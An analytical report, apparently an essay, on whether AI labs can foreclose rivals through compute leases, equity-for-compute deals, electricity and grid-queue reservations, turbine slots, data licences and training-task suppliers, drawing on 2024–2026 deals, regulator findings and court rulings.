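In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and over 300 megawatts of power. The data centre's owner, SpaceX, had absorbed xAI, the lab that makes the competing Grok models. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported the same figures and said that xAI would keep using a separate supercomputer, Colossus 2. Anthropic then rented part of Colossus 2 too, according to an update to Simon Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026).

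Anthropic's contract with SpaceX could end well before Anthropic had paid the full headline price. The fee was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its total on three years of fees. A week later, Elon Musk said the basic term was only 180 days, at SpaceX's request, because SpaceX "might need it back at some point". SpaceX would receive at most $7.5 billion over six months, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The companies later enlarged the arrangement to the $120.5 billion in the table.

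SpaceX had ordinary commercial reasons to rent out Colossus 1. It had already paid for the building and the chips, and Grok had too few users to need all the capacity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, quoted an analyst who expected the original lease to bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, most of it cash profit. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares and wanted to show investors that it had a cloud business. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the mixture of chips in Colossus 1 was poorly suited to training Grok, so SpaceX gave up less by leasing it than the number of processors suggests.

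If SpaceX had left the machines idle to slow Anthropic down, it would have given up $1.25 billion a month in rent, at the price in its prospectus. xAI's entire revenue in 2025 was $3.2 billion, or about $270 million a month. To cover the lost rent, Grok would have had to earn extra profit of nearly five times that monthly revenue. Much of the benefit would also have gone to OpenAI and Google, which would have picked up many of the customers Anthropic could not serve.

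The lease therefore suggests that a lab behind the leaders, with chips to spare, will usually earn more by renting them to a rival than by withholding them. It is weaker evidence about a leading lab whose data centres are full. Google is a better test of that case because it competes with Anthropic at the frontier and has plenty of uses for compute, yet it has promised Anthropic large amounts of TPU capacity. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Google has even rented compute from SpaceX, for $920 million a month. Google owns shares in Anthropic, though, so it gets back some of what it loses when Claude takes customers from Gemini.

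SpaceX can still harm Anthropic by taking the capacity back. Musk said SpaceX would offer "a reasonable off-ramp", but it would most want the chips when compute was scarce, which is also when Anthropic would struggle most to replace them. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion at the original scale of the deal. SpaceX could therefore demand a higher rent, since Anthropic would rather pay somewhat more than move. Musk also claimed a right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, although Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract includes that right.

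### Equity-for-compute deals

In an equity-for-compute deal, a cloud provider or chip designer invests in a lab that also promises to buy its products. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists. The deal works as follows:

1. Microsoft and Nvidia pay Anthropic for shares.
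2. Anthropic promises to spend a minimum amount on Azure over several years.
3. Microsoft, now sure of a customer, sets aside capacity for Anthropic and fills it with Nvidia's chips.
4. Anthropic pays Microsoft as the capacity arrives, so some of the investors' money returns to them as revenue.

Critics call cloud providers' and chipmakers' investments in AI labs circular, because a supplier can increase its own sales by funding its customers. Anthropic, however, must get most of the money it has committed to spend from customers, lenders and other shareholders, even after counting some earlier investments by its suppliers. Its minimum spending commitment to Microsoft has grown to $44.9 billion, three times the maximum that Microsoft and Nvidia together agreed to invest. Amazon's 2026 agreement provides up to $20 billion in investment, about 18% of what Anthropic must spend with Amazon, and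 Google's provides up to $30 billion, about a quarter of what Anthropic must spend with Google.

A cloud provider that invests in a lab it also supplies takes two risks on that lab, one as a shareholder and one as a supplier. Suppose the provider buys $10 billion of the lab's shares, and the lab commits to spend $30 billion with it over six years. The provider spends $24 billion on building and running the capacity. If the lab meets its commitment, the provider earns $6 billion on the contract, plus any gain on the shares.

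Suppose demand for the lab's models collapses after two years, when the lab has paid $10 billion. If the lab still has money, it must pay the other $20 billion for machines it hardly needs, and its shareholders bear the loss. They would bear the same cost if the lab chose to pause its training. If the lab runs out of money, the provider has to find other tenants. At half the original rent, it would collect $10 billion from them and lose $4 billion on the data centre. It could also lose the $10 billion it invested in the lab. A provider that had never bought shares would lose only the $4 billion.

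In a mild slump, Anthropic's shareholders would bear most of the cost, since the company's cash and investments would cover its minimum payments for some time. Anthropic could not rely fully on its partners for more money. Zinner explains that Google can defer part of its promised funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. That funding could therefore be delayed just when Anthropic needed it. Amazon can recover $6.2 billion of older loans by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under other agreements.

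In a severe slump, losses would spread to companies that lent against the chips. Rijo reports that Broadcom's $42 billion financing line for chip rent charges 9% interest. At that rate, each dollar of rent that Anthropic finances would grow to a debt of $1.54 after five years if it paid nothing. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a separate plan in which investors would lend about $36 billion to a company set up to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would support the chips' resale value for holders of the safest debt, about $31 billion, but not for holders of the riskiest $4.5 billion. Augment could not confirm that the deal had closed.

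These deals also affect who gets scarce compute. A supplier that owns part of a lab has a reason to serve it before labs it has no stake in. But the biggest suppliers now own shares in more than one leading lab. Microsoft, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so refusing compute to one to help the other would hurt its own investment.

### Could labs have paid for compute on their own?

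Defenders of these partnerships argue that young labs could never have afforded frontier-scale compute without them. When Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the lab's co-founder Greg Brockman said that building increasingly powerful AI "requires a lot of capital for computational power" (GamesIndustry.biz, *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*). SiliconANGLE (2019) expected the money to help OpenAI keep up with Google and Facebook, which could fund research from their own profits. By this argument, the partnerships increased the number of leading labs in the market. Without them, big technology companies might have bought these labs outright, as Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

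This is a good argument for letting clouds invest in labs, but a weaker one for exclusivity. In 2019, OpenAI had little revenue to offer a lender, and Microsoft might not have built special supercomputers for a customer that could leave once they were ready. Microsoft may therefore have required exclusivity to make the deal. But Google and Amazon began funding Anthropic in 2023 even though each knew Anthropic could buy computing from the other. By then, OpenAI had shown how valuable a leading lab could become, so later labs could get money on looser terms.

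A lab that fails to attract a partner gets none of these benefits and may be worse off than if the deals didn't exist, because it has to compete for compute with labs whose suppliers also fund them. The partnerships can therefore increase the number of leading labs while making it harder for other labs to join them.

### What competition authorities found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their deals. A year later, its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud providers had received equity, shares of revenue, and some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money invested in them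 on their partners' cloud services.

The FTC staff had three main concerns. The partnerships might make it harder for other companies to get compute and engineers. They might make it harder for the labs to change clouds, because of contract terms and the technical work involved. They might also give the cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that competitors could not get. The staff presented these as matters to watch and did not conclude that any of the deals broke the law.

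Since then, OpenAI has won the right to use other clouds. This eases the concern about contract terms, although OpenAI's huge Azure commitment still ties it to Microsoft. The concern about other companies' access to compute has probably grown, because Anthropic alone has since signed minimum commitments of $276.2 billion with the three largest clouds.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked whether the partnerships amounted to mergers. It closed its review of Amazon and Anthropic in September 2024 because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small. In November 2024, it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for compute. The authority stressed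 that this decision was about its power to review the partnership under merger rules and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

The European Commission also found that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced this in June 2024 and said the Commission was asking for more information about the exclusivity clauses and their effect on competitors. Most of the exclusivity that Microsoft and OpenAI had announced had ended by April 2026.

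Merger reviews are poorly suited to detecting foreclosure because a cloud provider can reserve most of its machines for a lab without either company controlling the other. In 2025 the OECD suggested that authorities look at shares of forward orders, which would address the problem more directly. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the $578 billion of orders that Amazon's cloud business had yet to fill in September 2026. Those orders cover every kind of cloud service, so Anthropic's share of Amazon's future AI capacity is probably higher. An authority would need Amazon's internal figures to know how much AI capacity is left for other labs.

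## Electricity, grid connections and generating equipment

A cloud provider that has promised compute to a lab needs electricity to run the chips. It can reserve the output of a power plant, a place in the queue for a grid connection, or a manufacturing slot for a turbine or transformer. Holding one of these without the others may be useless. A company with a 20-year contract for nuclear power still can't run a data centre if the local utility can't connect it until 2032.

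### The output of a power plant

In a power purchase agreement, a buyer agrees to buy electricity from a power plant's owner for many years, usually at a price fixed in advance. The buyer negotiates directly with the owner and often pays nothing until the plant delivers electricity. All three buyers in the table train their own AI models.

| Buyer and seller | Plant | Megawatts | Length | Effect on supply |
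|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Constellation, September 2024 | Three Mile Island Unit 1, closed since 2019 | About 835 | 20 years | Brings back a closed plant |
| Amazon and Talen, June 2025 | Susquehanna, a working nuclear plant in Pennsylvania | Up to 1,920 | Until 2042 | Redirects existing output |
| Meta and Vistra, January 2026 | Three working nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | About 2,600 | 20 years | Redirects about 2,180 MW and adds about 430 MW through upgrades |

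A contract that redirects an existing plant's output to a data centre reduces the supply for other customers less than it seems to. A 1,000-megawatt data centre draws the same 1,000 megawatts from the regional grid whether its owner has a contract with a nuclear plant or buys on the open market. The data centre's demand tightens supply for other customers, while the contract mainly determines who gets paid and at what price. If the contract keeps an old plant from closing, it also protects supply.

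For the same reason, a buyer can't do its rivals much harm by holding a contract it doesn't need. The plant keeps running, and the buyer or the seller sells the power to someone else. Suppose a company has contracted for 835 megawatts at $30 per megawatt-hour above the market price. If the plant runs 90% of the time, the company loses about $200 million a year by reselling the output, and its rivals can still buy electricity.

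A data centre wired directly to a power plant can take electricity that would otherwise go to the grid. Amazon and Talen first planned to supply a campus beside the Susquehanna plant this way. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, refused to let them increase the amount of power supplied directly. FERC confirmed the refusal in April 2025, as the Troutman Energy Report recounts, but said other companies could still propose such arrangements. Amazon and Talen then rewrote their deal so the power would travel over the grid.

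The largest projects now include their own power plants. SoftBank's "Flagship" project in Ohio combines roughly 10 gigawatts of data-centre demand with about 10.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, according to *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* (Howland, 2026). If SoftBank builds all of it, the project will produce about as much power as it uses, but its turbines will have to come from a fixed supply that other buyers also want.

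### A place in the connection queue

To get a grid connection, a developer applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load. Utilities generally study applications in the order they arrive. Getting a connection is separate from buying electricity. Ohio law, for example, lets customers choose their power supplier, while the local utility runs the wires.

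An unused place in the queue for grid connections can block other applicants. Suppose a substation has room for another 300 megawatts. Developer A applies for all of it but has no tenant and no finance. Developer B, which is ready to build, then applies for 100 megawatts. The utility has to assume that A will use the full 300 megawatts, so it tells B to wait for a new transmission line. This could delay B by several years, even if A never builds its data centre.

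Speculative applications have been common because they used to cost very little. A developer looking for one 500-megawatt site might apply to five utilities and create 2,500 megawatts of apparent demand. Others apply hoping to sell a site at a profit once a utility has promised it power. Developers can do this without intending to harm rivals, as can the labs that order too much compute out of caution.

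Inflated queues can also raise prices. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power plants years ahead to be available. If it expects demand that never appears, customers pay for plants they don't need.

Utilities and regulators have responded with deposits, minimum payments and deadlines. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, also requires large customers to disclose whether they have applied for the same project elsewhere in the state.

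### AEP Ohio's tariff

AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP), had received so many applications that it stopped accepting new data-centre requests in central Ohio. In July 2025 the state's utilities commission ordered it to adopt a special tariff for data centres, which PUCO (2025) described as protecting other customers while letting data centres continue to thrive. The tariff covers new sites of 25 megawatts or more. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets out what an applicant has to do:

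1. It must control the land and pay for a study, which costs $10,000 to $100,000 depending on the size of the project.
2. It has 60 days to sign once AEP Ohio offers a contract.
3. If it cancels, or delays by more than a year, it must repay AEP Ohio's full construction costs.
4. Once connected, it has up to four years to reach full demand, followed by eight years at that level. It pays for at least 85% of its contracted capacity in those eight years if the site is a large one, whether it uses the power or not.

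According to the law firm Vorys, an applicant that misses a deadline counts as having withdrawn and has to rejoin at the back of the queue. Once a customer has signed, the tariff works as a take-or-pay contract. The customer can leave its capacity idle for years as long as it keeps paying, and no rule requires the capacity to go to someone who would use it.

Leaving a contract early saves a customer almost nothing. One with a four-year build-up can't leave until after the ninth year, and must then pay an exit fee equal to three more years of minimum charges, which brings the total to the twelve years it signed for.

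An AEP Ohio customer can ask to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, but both must declare in writing that no money changed hands beyond the costs of the transfer. This removes the profit from reserving capacity just to resell it. It also stops a lab that urgently needs power from paying another company to give up capacity.

Data center developers' requests for power from AEP Ohio shrank once they had to commit money. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reports that developers had asked for about 30,000 megawatts, roughly three times the peak demand of all AEP's Ohio customers. They paid for studies of projects totalling about 13,000 megawatts, then signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts, or 19% of the original requests. AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025) gives the original total as 38,000 megawatts, which would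 lower the signed share to 15%.

More than half of the requested capacity dropped out over a study fee of at most $100,000, although even a small project would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The next 7,000 megawatts or so are harder to interpret, because some developers may have had real plans but been unable to meet the contract's financial terms.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes the claim of success. It says AEP never used the 30,000-megawatt figure for planning, and AEP's own forecast supports the association on this point. In September 2025, AEP counted only the projects that had paid for a study, reduced their total demand by 15%, and told PJM to expect 11,100 megawatts from them. Developers later signed for about half that amount, so payment of the study fee alone was a poor basis for a forecast. The association also objects to rules that single out one industry,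 and it took the case to the state's supreme court in November 2025 (*OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff*, 2025).

The tariff has not reduced serious demand. In October 2026, AEP reported 84,000 megawatts of contracted large loads across all the states it serves, up 22% (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). Most of the increase came from one 10,400-megawatt data centre that SoftBank's SB Energy is developing in Ohio. AEP's backed requests in Texas under Senate Bill 6 also grew, from 13,000 to 36,000 megawatts in a few months, according to Utility Dive.

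These rules favour companies that signed early or have more money. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff, more than twice the 5,642 megawatts that developers signed for when it first offered contracts under the tariff. The earlier customers are exempt from the tariff for now, so they hold their capacity on easier terms than later ones.

The collateral requirement favours wealthy companies. Suppose a data centre's minimum charges total $240 million over the contract. A company with strong credit ratings and more than $1.2 billion in cash puts up nothing, but any other company must provide a guarantee or collateral of $120 million when it signs. Microsoft and Google would have no trouble, while a young lab would need a rich sponsor to sign alongside it. A rule that discourages speculators can therefore also slow a real competitor, much as TSMC's reported credit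 limits would.

### Turbine and transformer slots

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection often turn to gas turbines, but the three main manufacturers have few available for early delivery. In August 2026, Jaffe (2026) put the backlogs at 116 gigawatts for GE Vernova, 69 for Siemens Energy and 35 for Mitsubishi. GE Vernova was by then taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026).

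A buyer normally pays a deposit to reserve a slot on the production line and converts the reservation into a firm order later. More than half of GE Vernova's backlog, 63 gigawatts, consisted of reservations in July, according to Turbomachinery International (2026). Some holders may drop out, but customers had converted another 10 gigawatts of reservations into firm orders in the previous quarter.

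An abandoned turbine slot does less damage than an abandoned place in a grid queue, because the manufacturer can build the same turbine for the next customer. A reservation blocks others only while its holder keeps it. To keep a turbine from a rival permanently, the holder would have to buy it and leave it unused, which would be expensive. In October 2025, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, accepted an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt as a fair illustration of the market, according to Utility Dive. That is $2.5 billion per gigawatt, probably for a complete plant rather than the turbine alone.

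Turbine makers are expanding, partly because customers have reserved turbines so far ahead. In October 2025, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no reason to build more than 20 gigawatts a year. By July 2026, the company was planning for 24 gigawatts a year in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises only in those two years, clearing the backlog it had that July will take until early 2031. A lab placing its first order now can do little to bring that date forward.

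Transformers have long waits too. In 2025, buyers of the largest ones typically waited two to three years. Engineers often design them for a particular site, so a buyer who gives one up may not be able to pass it on to another project.

### Federal rules on large loads

The United States still has no single national rule for connecting data centres. In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told FERC to write one that would require customers of 20 megawatts or more to pay deposits, penalties for withdrawing, and the full cost of grid upgrades. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their existing rules or propose better ones within 60 days.

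FERC's six orders "do not change any tariff", according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. In them, FERC asks for faster studies, safeguards that stop the cost of connecting data centres from falling on other customers, and new kinds of service for customers that can cut their demand when the grid is strained. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested counting any new customer with a peak demand of 50 megawatts or more at one site as a large load.

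In October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large customers first in a power shortage if they hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On November 16 the grid operators filed proposals with FERC for connecting large customers. PJM now proposes to study new data centres and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

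A one-year study would shorten the wait considerably, but it would not add transmission lines. FERC has also said it wants to protect existing deals, so companies that signed early would keep their places whatever the new rules require of latecomers.

Some regions already offer a faster way to connect. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, can connect a large customer for up to seven years if the customer accepts interruptions. A lab could use such a connection for training, since it can save a training run partway through and resume later. Using it to serve the lab's own customers would be riskier, unless the lab had backup power or could move the work elsewhere.

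### Can a lab shut out a rival through power?

Driving up the price of electricity would do little to raise a rival's costs, because electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $10 billion a year, mostly for chips. At $60 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $525 million a year. Doubling the electricity price would add only about 5% to the total, and few labs would give up a data centre over that.

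If a lab has the money and the chips but must wait three years for a grid connection, its rivals can train several generations of models in the meantime. To cause such a delay, though, a company would have to tie up the good sites in many regions at once, because a lab that can't get power in central Ohio can try Texas or another country.

A lab would also struggle to buy exclusivity from a utility. AEP says that, as a regulated utility, it has to serve everyone, and federal law forbids undue discrimination in transmission. Independent power producers and turbine makers are freer to choose their customers, but there are many producers, and the turbine makers' order books are too large for one lab to dominate. Even SoftBank's 10.2 gigawatts are less than 5% of the three big makers' combined backlog.

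Labs can also generate power on site with smaller machines. At Colossus 1, xAI ran portable gas turbines when the local grid couldn't supply enough. GE Vernova's orders in one quarter of 2026 included 61 small turbines based on aircraft engines, compared with 52 of its large ones. On-site plants usually cost more to run than a grid connection and may need air-pollution permits, but they can save years of waiting.

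These alternatives are weakest for the largest training sites. A lab that wants several gigawatts in one place by 2028 needs a large grid connection or many turbines, and other companies have already claimed most of both. At this scale, a company that reserved early has an advantage, even if it reserved only what it needed.

There is no public evidence that a lab has bought power to deny it to a rival. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement behind AEP Ohio's tariff, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). Lower minimum payments would have made it cheaper to hold idle capacity, but any large customer would want them, so the companies' opposition is weak evidence that they wanted to block rivals.

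Stronger evidence of pre-emption would be a lab that paid for a grid connection for years without using it while a competitor waited in the same queue. A contract that barred a plant's owner from selling to other labs would be stronger still, since Alcoa's covenants barred power companies from supplying other aluminum makers.

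## Data licences and training-task suppliers

Unlike a gigawatt of power, a newspaper's archive is still available to other labs after one lab has trained on it, and the publisher can sell the next lab a copy at almost no cost. An ordinary data licence therefore forecloses nothing by Krattenmaker and Salop's measure.

A licence keeps data from rivals only if the seller promises not to license it to them, if they can't afford the price, or if the contract includes a most-favoured term, which guarantees the buyer the lowest price the seller gives anyone. Suppose a publisher could license its archive to three large labs for $50 million a year each and to ten start-ups for $5 million each, earning $200 million. If the large labs have most-favoured terms, selling to the start-ups for $5 million would force the publisher to charge the large labs $5 million too, and its income would fall to $65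 million. The publisher would earn more, $150 million, by keeping the price at $50 million and selling nothing to the start-ups. Few licences are public, so it is hard to know how many contain such a term.

### What the known licences cost

| Seller and buyer | Price | Length | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google, early 2024 | About $60 million a year | Two to three years for Reddit's licences generally | No, Reddit signed with OpenAI in May 2024 |
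| Informa, an academic publisher, and Microsoft, May 2024 | Over $10 million at first, then yearly payments | Until 2027 | No |
| News Corp and OpenAI, May 2024 | Over $250 million in total, partly in credits | Five years | No exclusivity announced |
| New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Several years | No exclusivity announced |
| Disney and OpenAI, December 2025 | Warrants to buy OpenAI shares | Three years | For the first year |

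Reuters reported the price of the Reddit deal, and the Wall Street Journal reported the prices of the News Corp and New York Times deals. Informa told its investors that Microsoft's access was non-exclusive.

Most of these licences seem to be non-exclusive, and sellers have good reason to prefer that. A publisher that could sell to three labs at $50 million a year each would want at least $150 million a year for exclusivity, so a lab would pay an extra $100 million a year to deny the archive to others. That could be worthwhile for records that nobody else holds, but it rarely is for news, because other newspapers cover many of the same events and any one archive is a small part of what a model trains on.

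The sums are also small by AI standards. News Corp's deal averages about $50 million a year, and Anthropic spent a hundred times that on short-term compute in one quarter of 2026.

### Disney's exclusive year

In December 2025, Disney announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short videos with more than 200 Disney characters. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Bob Iger says Disney’s $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an ‘opportunity’*, reported that the three-year deal would be exclusive for only part of its term. Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told CNBC that the exclusivity would last one year, according to Storyboard18's *Disney–OpenAI partnership grants one year of exclusivity before opening doors to rivals* (2025).

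Disney described a licence to generate pictures of its characters and mentioned no right to train on its films. A rival without the licence might have lost some users who wanted to make Mickey Mouse videos, but its models would have been just as capable. An exclusive licence is worth little unless the owner stops everyone else from using the work for free, and Disney had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter over its use of Disney material.

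The exclusive year probably never began. In March 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and wind down its partnership with Disney. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) also reports that the deal involved no cash licence fee, only warrants. The companies had never finalised the deal and no money had changed hands, according to The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026).

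Disney has since worked with several companies. In August it agreed to let TikTok users make videos from its films and shows (CBS News, *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars*). In November it began working with Adobe on AI models tailored to its properties (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). If Disney had committed exclusively to Sora for all three years, it would have had to renegotiate before making these deals.

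### How copyright sets the value of a licence

An exclusive data licence gives a lab an advantage mainly when the law requires the owner's permission for training. The owner can then decide which labs train on the work, and rich labs can pay more. If labs may lawfully train on any text they can obtain, rivals can get most of the same material without a licence.

American courts have not settled whether AI labs can legally train on copyrighted books without permission. In the summer of 2025, Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The same summer, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) stresses that the authors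 had offered no evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria suggested that authors with better evidence could win, for example by showing that large numbers of AI-written books were displacing theirs.

Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. In 2024, HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would license each book for three years for $5,000, split equally between author and publisher. Anthropic paid about 60% of that licence fee per book and got no right to use the books in future.

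Alsup had also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them. At $20 a copy, buying the same 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million. If other courts agree, the cost of buying and scanning a copy will limit what labs pay for book licences. That limit won't apply to private databases, because labs can't buy copies of them at retail.

Anthropic could easily afford the settlement by the time the judge approved it. It equalled about 12 days of revenue at the company's second-quarter 2026 rate, but a bill of that size would put most young labs out of business.

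Copyright owners won an important ruling in September 2026, when a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence for training a legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls it the first ruling of its kind by an American appeals court. The court stressed that Ross's product was not generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

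The Ross case shows how an owner can keep data from a competitor without an exclusive contract, and how a start-up can lose access to the market long before a court decides whether it broke the law. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused Ross a licence and that Ross then got the material through another company. Ross shut its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeals court ruled.

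Sag (2025) points out in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the trial judge in that case also counted harm to Thomson Reuters' market for AI training data. Before the appeal ruling, the law firm Sterne Kessler thought some courts might recognise such markets while they were still emerging. If they do, every licence a big lab signs is evidence that a market exists, which makes it harder for the next lab to defend copying without a licence. The big lab would face the same rule, but it could better afford to pay for licences.

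The New York Times' case against OpenAI could matter much more to labs. At the start of November, the court had not yet ruled on fair use, and the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At the usual legal minimum of $750 a work, damages would come to $8.1 billion, though the court might count fewer works. The Justice Department has told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

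The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued in that case that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably was not. On that view, labs could train on old articles without paying but would need a licence to show today's news.

European Union law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved its rights. For online works, the owner must do this in machine-readable form. An owner that opts out can sell permission, including on exclusive terms. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of new general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI liable because its models had memorised song lyrics, which the court said the exception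 for analysis did not cover. The same month, London's High Court found that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about training, which had taken place outside Britain.

Strict rules on training data tend to help early labs if they arrive late. Those labs trained on free data and can now pay for licences out of revenue, while a newcomer has to pay before it has any customers. But a newcomer has no liability for past copying, and a data owner could offer it a lower price unless a most-favoured-customer clause prevents it.

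### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Labs also pay for data that people create to order. Labellers compare a model's answers, correct its mistakes and write examples for it to imitate. Scale AI was one of the largest companies organising this work, and it served several competing labs.

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale said it would stay independent and protect its customers' data. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year but now planned to leave. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but said it had begun winding down that work before the deal. A month later, Scale cut about 200 jobs, 14% of its staff.

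These customers left without an exclusive contract forcing them out. A labelling company learns what a lab's models do badly and what the lab wants them to do next, and customers could not easily check that this information would not reach Meta.

Google and the others could turn to Surge, Turing, Mercor or Handshake, so they probably lost some time switching but not their supply of labelled data. Meta owned nearly half of Scale, so it bore part of the cost of the lost orders. Meta is therefore unlikely to have bought the stake to deprive its rivals, and hiring Wang is a more plausible motive. Labs still share suppliers. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor describes itself as the main supplier of data for AI agents to the leading labs, a position it would probably lose if one of them bought it.

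### Exclusive and shared training environments

Companies such as Mercor now also sell reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which a model attempts tasks. A grader scores each attempt, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. According to SemiAnalysis, copying websites for this purpose takes a lot of routine programming, so labs have outsourced much of it.

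Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, collected prices from 18 people at labs and suppliers. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. Two founders of environment companies independently said an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a shared one.

A lab would pay $10 million for 10,000 shared tasks at $1,000 each, and $40 million to $50 million for the same number of exclusive tasks. The environment company Mechanize estimates that a lab uses about $2,400 of compute on each task in training, or $24 million for all 10,000. Exclusivity would therefore roughly double the total cost, from $34 million to between $64 million and $74 million.

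The premium for exclusivity roughly equals what a supplier would lose by giving up sales to three or four other labs, as the Chicago School would predict. Secrecy explains most exclusive purchases better than a wish to deny rivals the tasks, since a rival can usually order similar ones from another supplier. Labs that build environments in-house do so partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and an exclusive contract offers some of the same protection.

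A large order can still hold back rivals by occupying a supplier's best people. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts were fairly easy to find but that managing them and checking their work was hard. One founder said this was what limited the company's revenue. A supplier can sell finished tasks to any number of labs, but its good reviewers can work on only a limited number of projects at once, so a lab that books them early gains an advantage, much as it would by booking compute.

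Barber and Denain report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion, so a compute shortage would probably hurt a lab more than having to pay exclusive prices for some of its tasks.

### Data from a lab's own users

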